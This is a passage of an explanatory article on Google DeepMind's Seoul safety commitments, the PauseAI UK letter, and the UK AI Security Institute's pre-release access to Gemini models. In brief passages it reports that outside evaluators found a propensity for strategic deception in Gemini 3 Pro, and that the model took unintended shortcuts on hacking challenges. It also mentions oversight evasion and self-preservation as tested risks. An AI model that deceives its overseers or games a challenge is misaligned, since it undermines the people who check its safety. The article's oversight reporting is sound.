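The case that Google violated Paragraph I, which requires companies to assess risks before deployment, is weaker. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the paragraph's "spirit" by publishing its first safety report late and without mentioning outside testing. A company can test a model in time but publish the results late, and Google says it ran internal tests before release. The delay matters mainly as a sign that the testing was incomplete.

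Google had also pledged in Seoul to "publicly report" what its models can do. Some people who follow AI safety pointed out online that this pledge has no deadline either. One of them preferred that companies report within a month of release, arguing that a launch-day deadline would lead to rushed tests and make safety staff prioritise badly. Others replied that most people would take such a pledge to mean reporting in time to be useful, and that Google should have said if it meant something else. The person who preferred the one-month window eventually agreed that Google had not fully complied, but did not care much about these commitments.

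A defender of the letter argued in the same discussion that it understated the case. They thought the late paperwork mattered less than what Google had just told TIME, because the institute loses much of its purpose if it can't see models before release. They also thought it fairly safe to assume that no other outside tester had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro before release either.

The first point is right about what matters for safety, but it fits the Seoul text poorly, because that text leaves outside testing largely to Google's discretion. The statements made at Bletchley better support a complaint about missing access. The guess about other testers is plausible, but Google's later survey answers don't prove it.

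### How Google and the government responded

In response, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis.

Google also said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release. TIME also reported that the handover came after 25 March. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quoted the same assurance without mentioning that timing. The statement may be literally true, because Google went on developing Gemini 2.5 Pro until June, but it is misleading on the central question of whether the institute tested the model before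 release.

Google's defenders noted that other companies disclosed less. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found no mention of outside testing for that model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. It took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

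TIME wrote that Elon Musk's company xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, a model released in July. But xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, nine days before TIME's article, so its claim was probably out of date.

These examples raise the question of why the letter singled out Google, though they don't show that Google kept its own promises. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too and had chosen Google because it was close by. British parliamentarians also have more influence over a lab in London than over one in California.

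On 2 July a parliamentarian had already asked the government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, did not give one in her written answer five days later, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, including Google DeepMind.

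Clark also welcomed Google's work on the risk of deceptive models and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. She did not say whether Google had complied or whether the institute had tested the model, though she could presumably have found out, since the institute is part of her department.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, as it tried to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

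### What counts as deployment

Google has come closest to meeting the demand on deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". This is wider than the signatories' definition because it includes private trials as well as public releases.

Google says in the framework that it tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment. It may skip this testing for small private trials if its reviewers consider the risk acceptable. The framework has no exemption for a public version labelled "experimental" or "preview", so the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 counts as an external deployment.

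The framework also requires approval from Google's reviewers for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches certain levels of capability in AI research or in evading oversight. This partly addresses the objection from some of the letter's critics that the greatest danger arises before a model is public.

Google had already stopped treating the preview label as a reason to delay publishing a detailed safety report. It released Gemini 3 Pro in preview on 18 November 2025, adding it to its search engine and chatbot the same day, and published a detailed safety report that month. It had not published the Gemini 2.5 Pro report until June.

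The letter may have had little to do with this, because Google had a separate reason to improve its testing and paperwork. In the summer of 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires qualified outside evaluators to assess models for the most serious risks. The code makes exceptions if a model is already proven comparably safe or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

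### A timetable for safety reports

The framework contains no timetable for publishing safety reports. The nearest thing to one is a Google spokesperson's statement to Fortune in April 2025 that the company would release a fuller report "once per model family".

Google DeepMind seems to have kept to that. In July 2026 it listed only one full safety report on its website, for Gemini 3 Pro. By then it had also released several other Gemini 3 models with shorter documents, such as *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May.

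A report on one model can reasonably cover a less capable related model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. In a card of 26 August 2026 for a group of audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise relies on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable models at the time.

The approach works less well when the later model is stronger. Early in 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, and published impressive scores but no safety results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the safety document, given the "dramatic jump in capabilities".

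The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first explanation. Google then said that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but objected to the delay and to Google's claim that they were optional. A published timetable would have prevented this argument, which resembled the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro the year before.

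### Who tested Gemini 3 Pro, and when

Google described its outside testers' work in far more detail for Gemini 3 Pro than it had when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that one set of evaluators sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Other evaluators found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at concealment.

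Google calls these testers "third party evaluator(s)" throughout the report without naming them or saying when they ran their tests. On this point, the report falls well short of what the signatories wanted.

The outside testers worked on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google judged from its own tests that the final version was not materially more capable, but readers have to take its word that the two were alike. Some difference between the tested and released versions is normal, because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and testers who wait for the final version may have no time to test it. Google also says the testers' findings informed its judgement on whether the model had reached a critical capability level, which suggests it had at least some of their results before it approved the release.

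The names appeared instead in Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, wrote there that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more".

This is the clearest public statement Google has made about giving the institute a model early. The post came out on launch day and used the past tense, so "early" almost certainly means before the public had the model. "Early" would also be an odd description of the kind of access the institute got to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

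Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not say how long the institute had the model, which version it received or whether its safety filters were off. They said that the private firms had assessed the model but only that the institute had been given access, so it isn't certain that the institute finished any tests before launch.

Early access mattered more for Gemini 3 Pro than for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the newer model solved 11 of Google's 12 hard hacking challenges and the older one solved six. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. It failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete attacks, which is partly why Google concluded it had not reached the critical level.

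Mowshowitz complained that he could not understand why Google didn't name its testers in the safety documents. He argued that if outsiders knew who the testers were, the testers could at least confirm the basic facts and say they had no grave objection to the release.

Other companies have disclosed more. Anthropic already provided roughly what the signatories were asking Google for. It reported that the institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch, and tested it for problems such as self-preservation. OpenAI named the institute as a tester of GPT-5 and listed the subjects it covered, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

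The institute could in principle fill the gap itself. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of hacking skills that named two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the institute is less free to discuss unreleased models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers work under confidentiality agreements before launch and need its approval to publish. If Google's terms are similar, disclosure is largely up to Google.

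### Do the newer agreements guarantee early access?

On 11 December 2025 Google signed an agreement with the British government that covers public services, science and AI security. Hassabis signed it alongside Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) says the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement lasts 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding".

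Rishi Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, but the agreement signed two and a half years later mentions only "priority" access. The same document also promises British scientists "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome, which Google had already announced, so the phrase does not normally imply that a model is unreleased. "Technical" may mean deeper access than ordinary customers get, such as a version without safety filters. Google could give the institute every Gemini model only after launch and still keep to the agreement.

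Google signed a separate research agreement with the institute, announced the same day. Isaac and Larter wrote that it would broaden the partnership "from testing to include wider, more foundational, research", which suggests that the testing would continue, but they made no promise about access before release. The company will share models, data and ideas for joint work on monitoring how AI systems reason, their emotional effects on users and their economic impact. The two sides also plan joint publications, from which the public may eventually learn more.

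The 2026 framework makes no firmer commitment. Google says it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, "where appropriate", and the framework does not mention the institute. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This could involve the institute before a release, but only after Google's own tests had found a serious problem, and outside testing is most useful for finding problems the developer missed.

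The institute may be getting more access than these documents promise. A Financial Times report offers weak evidence for this, because it called Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from the institute. The newspaper would have been less likely to call it the first if Google had also been withholding its 2026 models.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages that autumn, which left time for outside testing before everyone had the model, unlike the "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 September the company said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and give it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published its launch post on 13 October.

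Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that month, has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation risks, and a separate section headed "Working with Other Third Parties". The headings alone do not show whether the institute had access to the model before 30 September. In May, Google also made a testing agreement with the US government, its home government under the Seoul commitments.
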